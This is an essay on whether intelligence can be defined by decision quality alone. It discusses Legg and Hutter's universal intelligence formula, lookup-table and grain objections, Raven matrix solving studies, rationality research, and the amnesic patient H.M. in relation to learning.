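# Can intelligence be defined by decision-making alone? The problems of grain, learning and lookup tables

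## What it means to define intelligence by decisions

Researchers who study intelligence in people, animals and machines have not agreed on what the word means. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists some seventy definitions. Many share the idea that a system is intelligent to the degree that it decides well, that is, picks actions that reach its goals. To decide here means to select, in response to information, one of several options that the system could have taken. Definitions that measure intelligence this way are action-oriented. They are appealing because the same definition can cover a crow, a chess program and a company director, since it does not refer to brains, language or consciousness.

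This definition faces three objections. The first concerns grain, the size of the unit that counts as a single decision. People tend to associate good decisions with large choices, such as which career to enter, while IQ tests measure the ability to solve small abstract puzzles. The second is that the definition leaves out learning, in which a system's experience changes how it later decides. A system might choose well today and be unable to improve. The third concerns lookup tables, which are stored lists that pair each possible input with an output. A lookup table answers by retrieval alone, but a big enough table of good answers would be intelligent by this definition.

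The main replies to the objections are that solving a puzzle consists of many small decisions, and that intelligence makes sense only relative to an ecological niche, meaning the range of situations, resources and dangers that a kind of system has to cope with. The objections apply more to some versions of the definition than to others.

### McCarthy, Sutton and Bryson

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence as a field, gave the best-known short version. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The phrase "the computational part" excludes strength, speed and good tools, which also help to achieve goals. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, gives an example that shows why one would want to exclude them. A person who climbs into a robot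 of superhuman strength and precision can solve problems that the same person could not solve outside it, yet we would not call the pair more intelligent. Chen uses the example against definitions based on complex problem-solving. It does not count against McCarthy's definition, because the same person does the computing in both situations.

Asked whether there is a solid definition of intelligence that does not relate it to human intelligence, McCarthy answered "Not yet". The reason, quoted in the blog post *On the definition of intelligence* (2020), was that nobody could yet characterise in general which computational procedures deserve to be called intelligent. Retrieving a row from a lookup table is a computation, though a simple one, and McCarthy's answer does not settle whether it is one of those procedures.

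The word "goals" is also a problem, because it is unclear whether a thermostat has any. Richard Sutton, a leading figure in reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards), addressed this in a short post and again in a journal paper, *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence* (2020). According to Andy Matuschak's notes on Rich Sutton's *The Definition of Intelligence* (2016), the answer borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that whether a system has a goal depends on the stance an observer takes towards it. Someone who lives in the house does best to think of the thermostat as trying to keep a temperature, while a technician repairing it does better to think about its parts. A goal-seeking system is then one that people understand more usefully through its outcomes than through its mechanisms.

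On this interpretation, the status of a lookup table also depends on the observer. A stranger who deals with a large table of good answers will understand it through its outcomes, while someone who has the list can read off the next row. Sutton has elsewhere asked for more than good outcomes. In *What's Wrong with Artificial Intelligence* (2001), he complained that AI researchers applauded systems that worked well mainly because their designers had some insight into the problem, when the proper objective was to make the system responsible for its own decisions. A table of prepared answers falls well short of that standard, because whoever filled it in made the decisions beforehand. But this is a standard for AI research, and including it in the meaning of intelligence would require a further argument.

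Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who works on both natural and artificial intelligence, argues from biology in *A Role for Consciousness in Action Selection* (2012) that the essential role of intelligence is "to do the right thing at the right time". Natural selection preserves intelligence only for the advantage that the resulting actions bring. Timing matters as much as the choice of action, because thinking takes time and time is scarce. Bryson gives the example of male mollies, fish that mate with females of another species, the Amazon molly, and gain no offspring by it. They could presumably learn to tell the females apart, but a male that paused to look would fare worse, because it would lose the females of its own species to quicker rivals.

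In Bryson's account, plasticity compensates for the time lost to thinking. It is the ability to cope with problems and opportunities that change faster than evolution or slow habit can follow. Plants and single-celled organisms respond to their surroundings without modelling alternatives. Flexible thinking is thus one way to do the right thing at the right time, but an animal can also do so without it, and it is worth the time it takes for only some organisms.

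### Legg and Hutter's formula

The most exact version comes from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. Their paper *Universal Intelligence* (2007) starts with psychologists' definitions and extracts their common features: an individual has some goal in an environment it does not fully know in advance. Legg and Hutter say informally that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", where an agent is whatever makes the decisions.

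To turn the sentence into mathematics they break the agent's life into cycles. In each cycle the environment sends an observation and a reward, a number from 0 to 1 that indicates how good the agent's situation is, and the agent replies with one action from a finite list. The history is everything the agent has observed and done so far, rewards included. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. Legg and Hutter also allow rules that give only a probability for each action, and they identify the agent with its policy, for which they write π. The score of a policy is

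$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

The parts are as follows.

- μ is one environment: a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward, given the history. The goal sits inside it, since the environment fixes what earns a reward.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V is the total reward that the policy π can expect in the environment μ, averaged over chance.
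- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros have low complexity, because a short loop prints them. A long random string has no such shortcut.
- The factor 2 to the power of minus K(μ) is the weight of the environment. Each additional bit of complexity halves it.

In an invented example with only two environments, the simpler one has a complexity of 3 bits, and so a weight of 1/8, while the other has 5 bits and a weight of 1/32. Policy P expects a reward of 0.4 in the simple environment and 1.0 in the complex one, for a weighted total of 0.05 + 0.031 = 0.081. Policy Q expects 0.8 and 0.2, for a weighted total of 0.1 + 0.006 = 0.106. Q therefore counts as more intelligent, although P has the higher total expected reward before weighting.

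The formula uses expected reward, which keeps it a measure of decisions. Legg and Hutter imagine a game in which a questioner points to twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or No?". "Yes" wins the note and "No" loses it. Unknown to the player, answering "Yes" in the thirteenth round gets the player shot. A sensible player says "Yes" and dies, while a very dim one who has not noticed the pattern may say "No" and live. The sensible player still made the more intelligent choice. Chen objects to definitions by reward because a good result does not show whether the agent foresaw it. This is right for a single result, but luck has little effect over all the environments in E.

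V is the total reward over the whole interaction, so another of Chen's objections does not apply to the formula. Chen argues that looking at the reward at the moment of each action overvalues greedy agents, such as the child who eats one marshmallow now and forgoes several later. In Legg and Hutter's example of a playground slide, resting at the bottom gives a small reward in every cycle, while climbing gives none until the agent slides down. By their figures, one climb and slide yields more than five times the reward of two cycles of rest, so the patient policy scores higher.

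Legg and Hutter also compare some simple agents. One keeps a table of observations and actions, records which rewards followed, and usually repeats what has worked. Its table starts empty and fills with experience, unlike the table of ready-made answers in the objection. This crude learner scores above Deep Blue, the IBM computer that plays chess superbly but fails in nearly every other environment. The formula has no term for learning, but learning raises an agent's score indirectly, because the agent does not know which environment it is in, and a policy that ignored the past would waste most of its opportunities.

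Computing effort does not affect the score. Legg and Hutter argue that if a rat had human-level abilities, we would not call it more intelligent than a human because its brain was smaller. They differ from Bryson on this point. In their set-up the environment waits for the agent to move, so slow thought does not lower the score, and neither does the molly's stopping to look, unless somebody writes the delay into the environment. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, since no program computes K for every environment. Legg and Hutter offer a definition and leave building a workable test to later research.

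### A dispute over the weights

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) examine the formula using decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty. They read universal intelligence as a single-number measure of performance in decision-making. They welcome the attempt to judge decisions over a wide range of environments but reject the weighting, which Legg and Hutter justify by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data.

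Legg and Hutter's case for Occam's razor rests largely on what people already count as intelligent. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone says 10. A more complicated formula, a fourth-degree polynomial, fits the same numbers but gives 58 next, and an examiner would mark 58 wrong. Dominitz and Manski reply that "simplicity" is vague, that people differ enormously in how they interpret it, and that they know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be the true ones. They grant that machine-learning theory has an argument for simple models, but that argument concerns how well predictions generalise from the training data and does not assume that the truth is simple.

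Decision theorists usually work with a set of available actions, a set of possible states of the world, and a number for how good each action would be in each state. They first discard every dominated action, meaning one to which some alternative is at least as good in all states and better in at least one. Dominitz and Manski stress that there is no uniquely best way to choose among the actions that remain. In the example above, neither P nor Q dominates the other, since each does better in at least one state. Q comes out ahead only because of the weights, and if the two complexities were swapped, P would win by 0.138 to 0.05.

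Legg and Hutter admit a version of the problem. The value of K depends on which universal computer runs the programs, and a different choice can reorder the agents, though they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent ones. They also argue, without relying on the razor, that the weights must be unequal because there are infinitely many environments and no uniform distribution over them exists. That argument is sound, but it supports any weights with a finite sum. The criticism of these particular weights therefore still applies to every comparison in which neither policy dominates. It does not affect the more basic claim that intelligence should be measured by decisions, because a policy that does at least as well as another in every environment, and better in at least one, scores higher under any positive weights.

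### Every policy has a table

It follows from the definition of a policy that a finite table can exactly reproduce any deterministic policy, one in which the same history always leads to the same action, if the possible perceptions and the cycles are finite in number. The lookup-table objection depends on this. Consider a thermostat with such a policy that takes a reading every minute, either "cold" or "warm", and then switches the heating on or off. Before its first action it has seen one of 2 possible readings, before its second one of 4 possible series of readings, and before its third one of 8. The table does not need to list earlier actions, because the readings and the policy determine them. Three minutes of the thermostat's behaviour therefore take 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 rows, each pairing a series of readings with an action. In general, with n possible perceptions and T cycles, the table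 has n + n² + … + nᵀ rows.

The lookup table also grows very fast. One hour of the thermostat's operation takes about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ rows, while the rule "on if cold, off if warm" takes one line. Both produce the same behavior, but the rule does so by using the structure of the problem and the table by storing every possibility.

A table that lists an action for each history can also represent learning. A better thermostat might keep track of how long the room takes to warm up and adjust its timing accordingly. The record of past warming is part of the history, so histories with slow and fast warming occupy different rows, which can hold different actions. The device appears to adapt because it uses different rows as its history grows, though the table itself never changes. To represent a policy that acts at random, the table needs only an added column of probabilities and a source of randomness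 to select the action.

Legg and Hutter's formula does not rule out finite lookup tables, even though it sets no time limit and such a table must run out. Total reward never exceeds 1, so in any environment the reward that a policy can still expect to collect after cycle T shrinks towards zero as T grows. The weights of all the environments also sum to no more than 1. Therefore, for every deterministic policy and every margin, however small, some finite table scores at least as high as the policy minus that margin.

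A definition based only on decisions cannot distinguish a lookup table from a thinker that makes the same decisions, because the formula takes a policy as its input and the two have the same policy. The philosopher Ned Block based an objection to behavioural tests on an imagined machine that converses by looking up every reply. Legg and Hutter accept that their own measure cannot make this distinction. Other researchers want a definition that also considers how a system works internally. Legg and Hutter quote R. R. Gudwin, who holds that judging a system's intelligence requires examining its architecture and algorithms as well as its behaviour.

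### What a definition has to do

Whether this consequence counts against the definition depends on what a definition is for. Chen takes a standard from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who faced a similar confusion over the word "probability". Carnap wanted to replace a loose everyday concept with a more precise one that science can use. Such a replacement can be more or less satisfactory, but not true or false, and Carnap set four requirements for it.

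The new concept should match usage, so that people can apply it in most cases where they applied the old one. It may still differ considerably from the old one. Zoologists gained by adopting a concept of fish that excludes whales, although "fish" had once covered them. The new concept should be exact, with rules of use that connect it to other scientific concepts. It should be fruitful, which for Carnap meant useful in stating general laws, as temperature is. It should also be as simple as the other three demands permit. These demands can conflict. Chen points out that defining intelligence as the speed at which someone solves a thousand equations would be exact and simple, but far from what anyone means by the word.

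Disputes about intelligence often depend on what each side requires of a definition. The AI researcher Pei Wang defines intelligence as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, argues for giving somewhat more weight to success at tasks. It offers two reasons, and a critic could accept either one and reject the other. The first is an appeal to usage, that people already speak this way about animals and human experts. The second is an appeal to fruitfulness, that the change would bring the definition closer to a productive line of research on learning from rewards.

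The lookup-table objection also appeals to usage, since hardly anyone would call a list intelligent. Legg and Hutter can't answer it with the exactness of their formula, which nobody disputes. They can reply that Carnap tolerates odd results in marginal cases, and that a table too large to build is an extreme example of one. To seriously weaken the definition, the critic needs cases where it gives the wrong result for people, animals or machines that exist.

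Thórisson (2020) warns that if a working definition omits a key aspect of a phenomenon, researchers may unknowingly redefine their subject and study something else, with findings that apply only in part to the original. The objection that defining intelligence by decisions leaves out learning is of this kind. François Chollet's rival definition, for instance, measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. On that view, someone who scores only the quality of decisions is measuring something other than intelligence.

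## A puzzle from an IQ test: large and small decisions

When people praise someone's decisions, they usually mean large ones, such as which job to take, whom to marry, or whether a firm should enter a new market. Many people make these decisions badly but are very good at abstract puzzles, such as completing number series, and we still call them intelligent. If intelligence is the quality of a system's decisions, we seem to be wrong to call them that, and an IQ test, which contains no decisions about jobs or marriages, seems to measure something else.

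A test item also lacks much of what people associate with deciding. The test taker has nothing to weigh up, because one answer is right whatever they prefer. A child with no interest in the puzzles may still get most of the answers right on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a widely used test of reasoning about patterns. Since the right answers bring her nothing she wants, it is hard to say what she has decided well. Most people would still accept her high score as a sign of intelligence.

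A defender of the definition can reply that this objection describes decisions at only one grain. Solving a puzzle may look like giving a single answer but consist of dozens of selections, some of which take a third of a second. We can check whether it does on an actual test item.

### One matrix item, choice by choice

A Raven item shows a grid of three rows and three columns. The bottom right cell is empty, and the test-taker picks the missing figure from eight options printed below. Carpenter, Just and Shell (1990), in *What One Intelligence Test Measures*, describe an easy item that combines three rules. A grid that follows the same rules looks like this:

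| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | diamond, dark vertical line | square, striped vertical line | triangle, clear vertical line |
| Row 2 | square, clear horizontal line | triangle, dark horizontal line | diamond, striped horizontal line |
| Row 3 | triangle, striped slanting line | diamond, clear slanting line | ? |

At the coarsest grain, the puzzle takes one decision about which option to mark, and someone who guesses will be right one time in eight.

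Somebody who does not guess has to start by choosing two cells to compare. Suppose she takes the first two in the top row. They differ in shape and in the shading of the line, but the line runs in the same direction in both. She has to choose which feature to follow up. She picks shape and tests the idea that the number of sides changes steadily along a row. The counts are 4, 4 and 3 in the top row and 4, 3 and 4 in the second, so the idea does not fit, and she has to decide whether to patch it or drop it. She drops it and tests the idea that every row contains one diamond, one square and one triangle. This fits both complete rows, and the third row lacks a square.

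She could stop there and guess, or spend more time looking for another rule. In Carpenter and colleagues' item, three of the eight options contain a square with a line, so a guess among those three would be right one time in three. If she keeps looking, she can find that each row also has one dark, one striped and one clear line, and that the direction of the line stays the same within a row. The answer must therefore be a square with a dark slanting line, and only one option shows that. Stopping early is risky because some wrong options fit an incomplete set of rules. One, for instance, would satisfy a person who has worked out only the shading.

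People also choose a method. Liu (2023) distinguishes constructive matching, in which people work out the missing figure and then look for it among the options, from response elimination, in which they go through the options and rule out those that do not fit.

So the final mark on the page is the last of perhaps ten or twenty selections, each of which could have gone another way. This process does much better than guessing. On the 34 items that Carpenter and colleagues used in their main experiment, the median student got 23 right, while a guesser would get about four.

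### Gazes and spoken rules

That description of the solver is speculative, and people might instead solve these items in one step, by seeing the pattern. To check, Carpenter and colleagues had 12 students at Carnegie Mellon University solve the 34 items aloud while a camera recorded where they looked.

They print the full record of one student of roughly average ability, working on an item with the same structure as the grid above. Of its 60 gazes, which total about 23 seconds, only six fell on the answer options. The student first looked back and forth between the first two cells of the top row, then ran along the row several times, and mentioned the shapes first, then the lines, their shading, and finally their direction. Near the end, the student looked at the correct option for almost two seconds.

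Other students worked in the same piecemeal way. Carpenter and colleagues compared items that contained one, two or three instances of a single type of rule, in which each of three values appears once in a row. The average number of scans along a row or column rose from 7.2 to 11 to 25. The number of back-and-forth comparisons between two cells rose from 2.3 to 6 to 16.2, but the length of each comparison did not change. So on harder items, people made more small steps of the same size. They also stated the rules one at a time. When an item had two rules, they stated the first after about ten seconds and the second about ten seconds later.

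However, the number of gazes doesn't measure decisions alone. *Responses to Raven matrices*, a study of 159 people who took a 12-item version, found that people made more fixations and took longer to respond on visually complex items, and that they looked more often at cells near the centre of the grid than at the others. An item with three rules usually has more to see than an item with one, so part of the increase may come from looking rather than deciding. That explanation works less well for the spoken rules, which people stated separately and with long gaps between them.

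Difficulty also does not simply rise with the number of choices. For the type of rule just mentioned, the error rate was 29% with one instance, 29% with two and 66% with three. If each instance had an independent 29% chance of failure, the rates for two and three would be about 50% and 64%. The second instance apparently did not raise the error rate, but the third more than doubled it. Some of the items with three instances also had misleading cues about which figures belonged together, which probably explains part of the increase. On items with such cues, 74% of the errors came with remarks that showed the student had matched the wrong figures or could not match them at all. A few hard choices seem to affect difficulty more than the total number of choices does.

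### FAIRAVEN and BETTERAVEN

Carpenter and colleagues then wrote two computer programs to test whether such steps are enough to solve the items. Both programs consist of if-then instructions that compare neighbouring cells, look for a rule that covers the differences, and repeat until the rules account for everything in the row. FAIRAVEN, with 121 instructions, solved 23 of the 34 items, the same number as the median student, and tended to fail on the items that students found hard.

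FAIRAVEN failed some problems because it assumed that figures with the same name belonged together, squares with squares and lines with lines. It kept no record of this assumption, so it could not go back when the assumption led nowhere. It could also fail when the evidence suggested several rules at once, because it pursued all of them together until it could no longer keep track of them.

BETTERAVEN has 15 additional instructions that set goals and subgoals, record which ones it has reached, and undo assumptions that have not worked. It tests one rule at a time, in a fixed order of priority. It solved 32 items, about as many as the best student, and missed only the two that did not fit Carpenter and colleagues' classification of rules. When the researchers reduced its memory so that holding more than five rules pushed out some of its goals, it solved four fewer items. It solved eight fewer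 with room for four rules and eleven fewer with room for three.

This is good evidence for the small-decision reply. Much of the difference between a middling performance and an excellent one comes from deciding which hypothesis to try, when to give it up, and what remains to be done. These are all selections among options in response to information.

Another of Carpenter and colleagues' modifications fits less well with a definition based on decision-making alone. They removed a single rule from BETTERAVEN, according to which a figure appears in two cells of a row and is absent from the third. The program then failed nine more items and fell back to FAIRAVEN's level. It chose among rules as well as before, but the right rule was no longer among them. Each of the nine items also contained several rules, so the missing rule was not the only difficulty. Students also differed in whether they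 were familiar with this rule, although most of the others were familiar to all of them.

Solving a matrix item divides into small steps, and many of them are decisions. But a solver who never thinks of the right rule has not decided against it. Sometimes she has chosen to stop searching too soon, but coming up with an idea is still different from choosing one. The programs reveal little about how people come up with rules, because their designers supplied the list of rules and wrote the descriptions of the figures by hand. Carpenter and colleagues themselves describe this as recognising rules more than discovering them. Coming up with good options is not itself a decision, and it seems to be part of what the test measures.

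### Why scores on different tests go together

A critic might answer that this detail misses the main finding about IQ, which is that people who do better than average on one kind of mental test tend to do better on the others, including vocabulary and mental rotation. Statisticians can extract a single general factor, g, from these correlations, and it typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation in scores on a varied set of tests. If g is a general mental ability that people apply to every item, the small decisions are only expressions of that ability.

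Kovacs and Conway (2016) argue in *Process Overlap Theory* that the correlations can be explained without such a power. In their account, each test draws on several processes. Some are specific to a kind of material, such as words or shapes. Others are executive processes, which direct attention and keep goals in mind, and nearly every kind of test uses them. Scores on different tests rise and fall together because the tests use some of the same processes.

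For example, suppose that a vocabulary test depends equally on four processes, a, b, c and d, and a rotation test on a, b, e and f. Suppose too that being good at one process doesn't predict being good at any other. If each score is the sum of its four processes, the two tests will correlate at 0.5, because they share two of the four. A statistician would find a common factor even though no single ability exists.

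Kovacs and Conway acknowledge that the statistics cannot settle the matter, since models of overlapping processes and models with one general cause can fit the same correlations. They rely on other evidence, mainly from brain damage, which can impair a person's spatial abilities and spare the verbal ones, or the reverse. That would be odd if both relied on the same general ability. They also point out that g describes differences between people, so the last person alive after a meteor strike would still be able to reason but would have no g.

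For the grain objection, this means that g is compatible with an account of how a person solves an item. Kovacs and Conway's executive processes also closely resemble the bookkeeping that BETTERAVEN has and FAIRAVEN lacks. Carpenter and colleagues had found some support for such a link. They taught 45 students a strategy for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, which left them little to do except keep track of their subgoals. Errors on the puzzle correlated with errors on the Raven test at 0.77.

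Researchers disagree about how much this explains. Unsworth and Engle (2005) discuss studies suggesting that differences in difficulty between Raven items contribute little to the test's relation with working memory, the capacity to hold and use information over short periods. If managing many goals were the whole explanation, we would expect the hard items to contribute a lot.

### High scorers with poor judgement

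Even if the reply is right and puzzle-solving is a form of deciding, people who decide well in small matters often fail to do so in larger ones. The psychologist Keith Stanovich has spent much of his career documenting this.

Stanovich studies rationality, roughly the ability to act in ways that suit one's goals and to hold beliefs that fit the evidence. In the British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*, his group points out that IQ tests do not assess rationality directly. The group also reports that, in samples of university students, performance on many tasks that do assess it is surprisingly independent of cognitive ability. Myside bias, the habit of judging evidence by whether it favours one's own side, has almost no relation to intelligence in these samples.

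Stanovich and West (2008), in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, ran seven studies and found the same for many classic errors. These include the framing effect, in which people prefer a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate, and the sunk-cost effect, in which they persist with a bad investment because of what they have already spent. The framing result holds when each participant sees only one of the two descriptions, so nothing alerts a clever person to the comparison.

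The separation is not complete, because in a further experiment Stanovich and West found that people of higher cognitive ability avoid certain errors more often. These included denominator neglect, which leads people to prefer a draw with 8 winning tickets in 100 to one with 1 in 10, and belief bias, the tendency to call an argument valid because its conclusion is believable. In both cases, as in a test item, the person is given everything needed for the right answer. Ability may help mainly when people can tell that there is something to work out.

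University students are also a selected group, and their narrow range of ability makes any correlation look smaller than it would in the general population. *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne, 2021) reports that measures of rationality correlate positively and significantly with fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems. The studies it cites include work by Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2007) on decision-making competence, which is people's skill at a range of such judgement tasks. Even with a positive correlation, many people who score high on intelligence tests could still choose badly.

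These tasks are laboratory questions, closer in scale to a Raven item than to a choice of career or partner. If test scores diverge from the quality of people's decisions even on these tasks, they may well diverge further in life, where luck, temperament and other people have more influence, but these studies do not measure that.

The small-decision reply still holds, because it says only that solving a puzzle involves decisions. It doesn't imply that someone who is good at one sort of decision will be good at every sort. But an action-oriented definition has to cover every sort. By such a definition, someone who excels at matrix puzzles but repeatedly puts more money into failing investments is less intelligent than their puzzle-solving alone would indicate. In everyday usage, and in Stanovich's, that person is intelligent and irrational. A definition that merges intelligence and rationality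 can't describe the case as neatly. I count that as a real weakness, though a smaller one than the original objection claimed.

### What is left that is not a decision?

The reply may also make the concept of a decision too broad. If a glance from one cell to the next is a decision, then perhaps so is everything else that happens. Examples would include a stone rolling to the left of a tree rather than the right, and a pocket calculator writing a 2 and carrying a 1 when it adds 7 and 5. If all of this counted, we would learn very little by defining intelligence in terms of decisions.

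Requiring a decision to respond to information rules out the stone, because nothing in a stone registers where the tree is. The calculator still meets this requirement, because it registers the digits and would display something else if they were different.

Whether the calculator makes decisions then depends on the other requirement, that there be options which the system "could have taken". If this means that the system would have done something else given a different input, the requirement is too loose for the purpose, because the calculator and nearly any other machine with a keyboard would qualify. Requiring that the system might have done something else given exactly the same input is too strict, because no deterministic program, including BETTERAVEN, would then ever decide anything.

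A more useful reading lies between them: a system decides when it has several options at the same moment and some process in it ranks or compares them and selects one. When the evidence suggests several rules, BETTERAVEN decides, because it takes the rule with the highest priority and leaves the others for later. FAIRAVEN follows all of them at once, so it makes no decision at that point. The calculator makes no decision either, because it has only one thing it can do with 7 and 5.

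This repairs the reply because some mental steps no longer count as decisions. Seeing that a shape is a diamond is not normally a decision, and neither is remembering what "obdurate" means. Many IQ tests include vocabulary questions, and a person usually either knows a word's meaning or does not. The small-decision reply therefore covers reasoning puzzles such as Raven's much better than it covers IQ tests as a whole.

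The repair has a drawback for anyone who wanted a definition based on behaviour alone, like Legg and Hutter's formula. Somebody has to look inside a system to find out whether it ranked several options or had only one. Eye movements are a partial exception. They are outward actions that bring in new information, so a behavioural definition can count them. But the choice of which rule to test next is internal, and the computer models suggest that such choices make much of the difference.

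### Whose goal is it?

A decision is good or bad only relative to a goal. Comparing the first two cells of the top row makes sense for someone who wants the right answer, but is a waste of time for someone who wants to go home. The unwilling child decides well by the tester's goal whenever she finds the rule, but the best policy for her own goal may be to mark the first option on every page and leave.

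Neither standard works well alone. If we judge a child's choices by the tester's goal, as in Legg and Hutter's set-up, where the environment fixes the rewards, a child who marks answers at random out of boredom counts as unintelligent. If we judge them only by her own goal, she chose well, and the test doesn't measure her ability to reason. People usually want a test to measure how well she would choose if she did want the right answers. The fine-grained goals, such as finding what changes along the top row, are her own under either standard. She sets them herself once she has adopted the tester's goal, even if she adopted it only to finish the test.

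How much this matters in practice depends on how far scores rise when people care more about them, and the evidence on that has changed. *Role of test motivation in intelligence testing* (Duckworth, Quinn and colleagues, 2011) pooled experiments that offered people rewards for doing well, and estimated that incentives raised scores by 0.64 of a standard deviation, or nearly ten IQ points. Gignac (2018) pointed out that only two of the 46 samples consisted of adults, and suspected that money might help adults only on simple tests of speed.

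The authors retracted that paper in a notice dated 1 May 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *IQ study retracted in fallout from decades-old misconduct report* (2025). One of the studies they had pooled was by Stephen Breuning, a psychologist who had fabricated results in other research, and a journal had retracted that study a few months earlier. Without it, the effect was smaller but still statistically significant. After the effect was also corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive findings, it was about 0.16 of a standard deviation, or two to three IQ points, and no longer distinguishable from zero. The second half of the paper, which followed people over time, needed no correction, but the authors retracted the whole paper.

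In *Is Trying Harder Enough?*, Bates (2025) tried to measure the effect of effort directly. A first study of 393 adults showed why earlier surveys could mislead. When people rated their effort after a test, the ratings correlated with their scores at 0.24, but ratings given before the test correlated at only 0.03. People who felt the test had gone well probably concluded that they had tried hard.

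Bates then gave adults a spatial test twice and offered a random half of them £2 if they improved the second time. Among 500 people, the offer raised intended effort, but the estimated effect of that effort on scores was close to zero. In a repeat with 1,237 people, each standard deviation of effort raised scores by an estimated 0.27 standard deviations (95% interval −0.07 to 0.62). Bates concludes that trying harder does not raise scores. The second result is too imprecise to justify so firm a conclusion, because the interval includes both no effect and a large one.

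A more basic problem with applying these results to the child is that everyone in Bates's experiments had volunteered for a paid study, so the bonus could only make willing people slightly more willing. A child who does not care whether she is right can certainly lower her score by not trying. A high score is still good evidence of her ability, since nobody gets 30 of these items right through indifference, but a low score is much weaker evidence unless there is some reason to think she wanted to do well.

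## Deciding well without learning: an amnesic patient and a two-lever gamble

An IQ score measures how well someone decides during about an hour of puzzles, and does not directly show whether they will do better next month. A definition of intelligence based only on how well a system's present choices serve its goals also leaves out whether the system improves. Imagine a route planner that finds fast ways through a city but sends drivers to the same closed bridge every morning. Most of its decisions are excellent, but a critic would still say that it lacks something essential to intelligence, because nothing that happens to it affects what it does next.

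Psychologists have often made learning central to intelligence. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) quote several psychologists' definitions, including W. F. Dearborn's "capacity to learn or to profit by experience". If Dearborn was right, the route planner has no intelligence, however good its routes are.

### Wang's definition

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Pei Wang defends a modern version of this view, defining intelligence as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. A system has sufficient knowledge for a problem if it already has a procedure that solves the problem perfectly, and sufficient resources if it has the time and memory to run that procedure.

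An intelligent system normally has a limited capacity to store and process information. New tasks on any subject can arrive at any moment and put it under time pressure. It therefore cannot guarantee that any answer is the best one. It can only use its past experience to predict what will happen and divide its limited time among its tasks.

Wang uses "adapt" only for changes that take place within a single system's lifetime and depend on that system's experience, so the evolution of a species does not count. A change can be adaptive even if it makes things worse, as when a system adjusts sensibly to what it has seen but the future turns out differently. Wang looks at whether a system's choices follow from its experience, whereas an action-oriented definition would look at how well they serve its goals.

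For Wang, the opposite of intelligence is a constant ability, which we call instinct in animals and computation in computers. Wang accepts that instinct works better in surroundings that hardly change, where it is simpler and more efficient than intelligence. Neither works in completely unpredictable surroundings. Intelligence is an advantage when surroundings change, but not too fast or too radically.

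Wang offers this as a working definition, which prescribes how researchers should use a word, rather than a dictionary definition, which summarises how people already use it. A working definition may depart from common usage if it leads to better research. But the critic of the route planner also appeals to the ordinary meaning of intelligence, and we can check that appeal against how people describe someone who has lost most of the ability to learn.

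### The patient H.M.

In September 1953 the surgeon William Scoville operated on a 27-year-old man with severe epilepsy, known as H.M. He removed tissue from the inner side of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, which turned out to be crucial for forming new memories. *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (Scoville and Milner, 1957) reports that H.M. could no longer recognise the hospital staff or find his way to the bathroom. Ten months after his family moved to another house on the same street, he still did not know the new address. Half an hour after lunch, he could not name anything he had eaten or remember having had the meal. His mother reported that he did the same jigsaw puzzles day after day and got no better at them.

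The psychologist Brenda Milner tested him in April 1955. His IQ was 112, compared with 104 before the operation, and a large set of tests found no deficit in perception, abstract thinking or reasoning. Scoville and Milner suggest that his IQ may have risen slightly because he was less drowsy. His memory quotient, a score from a separate set of memory tests, was only 67. When he had to learn pairs of words, he got none of the hard pairs right and did not improve with practice. This gap between his IQ and his memory lasted for the rest of his life. *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I* gives his IQ as 116 at the age of 44 and 112 at 71 or 72.

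Other patients in the series also had memory scores far below their IQs. D.C., a doctor with schizophrenia, had an IQ of 122 and a memory quotient of 70 after a similar operation. He told Milner that he had arrived at the hospital the night before, though he had been there for six weeks. The surgeon had spared the hippocampus in another patient, I.S., who had an IQ of 122 and a memory quotient of 125.

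Scoville and Milner wrote that H.M.'s understanding and reasoning were "undiminished", and Squire and Wixted (2011) likewise describe profound forgetfulness without general intellectual loss. If learning were essential to intelligence as people ordinarily understand it, we would expect those who examined him to say that he had lost his intelligence.

A defender of Wang could answer that the IQ tests required little memory. Most of what a person needs is on the page, so H.M. had to remember an item only while he worked on it. He could do that, because even the patients with the worst memory loss could hold a three-figure number in mind for several minutes if nobody distracted them. Legg and Hutter make the related complaint that standard tests consist of one-off problems, which make it hard to see how quickly someone picks up a new skill. They prefer dynamic tests, in which a tester interacts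 with the person over time and can watch her adapt.

Wang argues that IQ tests nevertheless measure learning indirectly, because people are born with similar problem-solving abilities and those who solve problems better must therefore have learned better. The inference fails for computers, because someone can design a program that does well on an IQ test but can learn nothing else. It also fails for H.M. if we want to know how well he could learn in 1955, because his score reflected learning from before the operation. According to Skotko et al. (2004), he had normal memory for general knowledge acquired before 1953 but was profoundly impaired at acquiring more.

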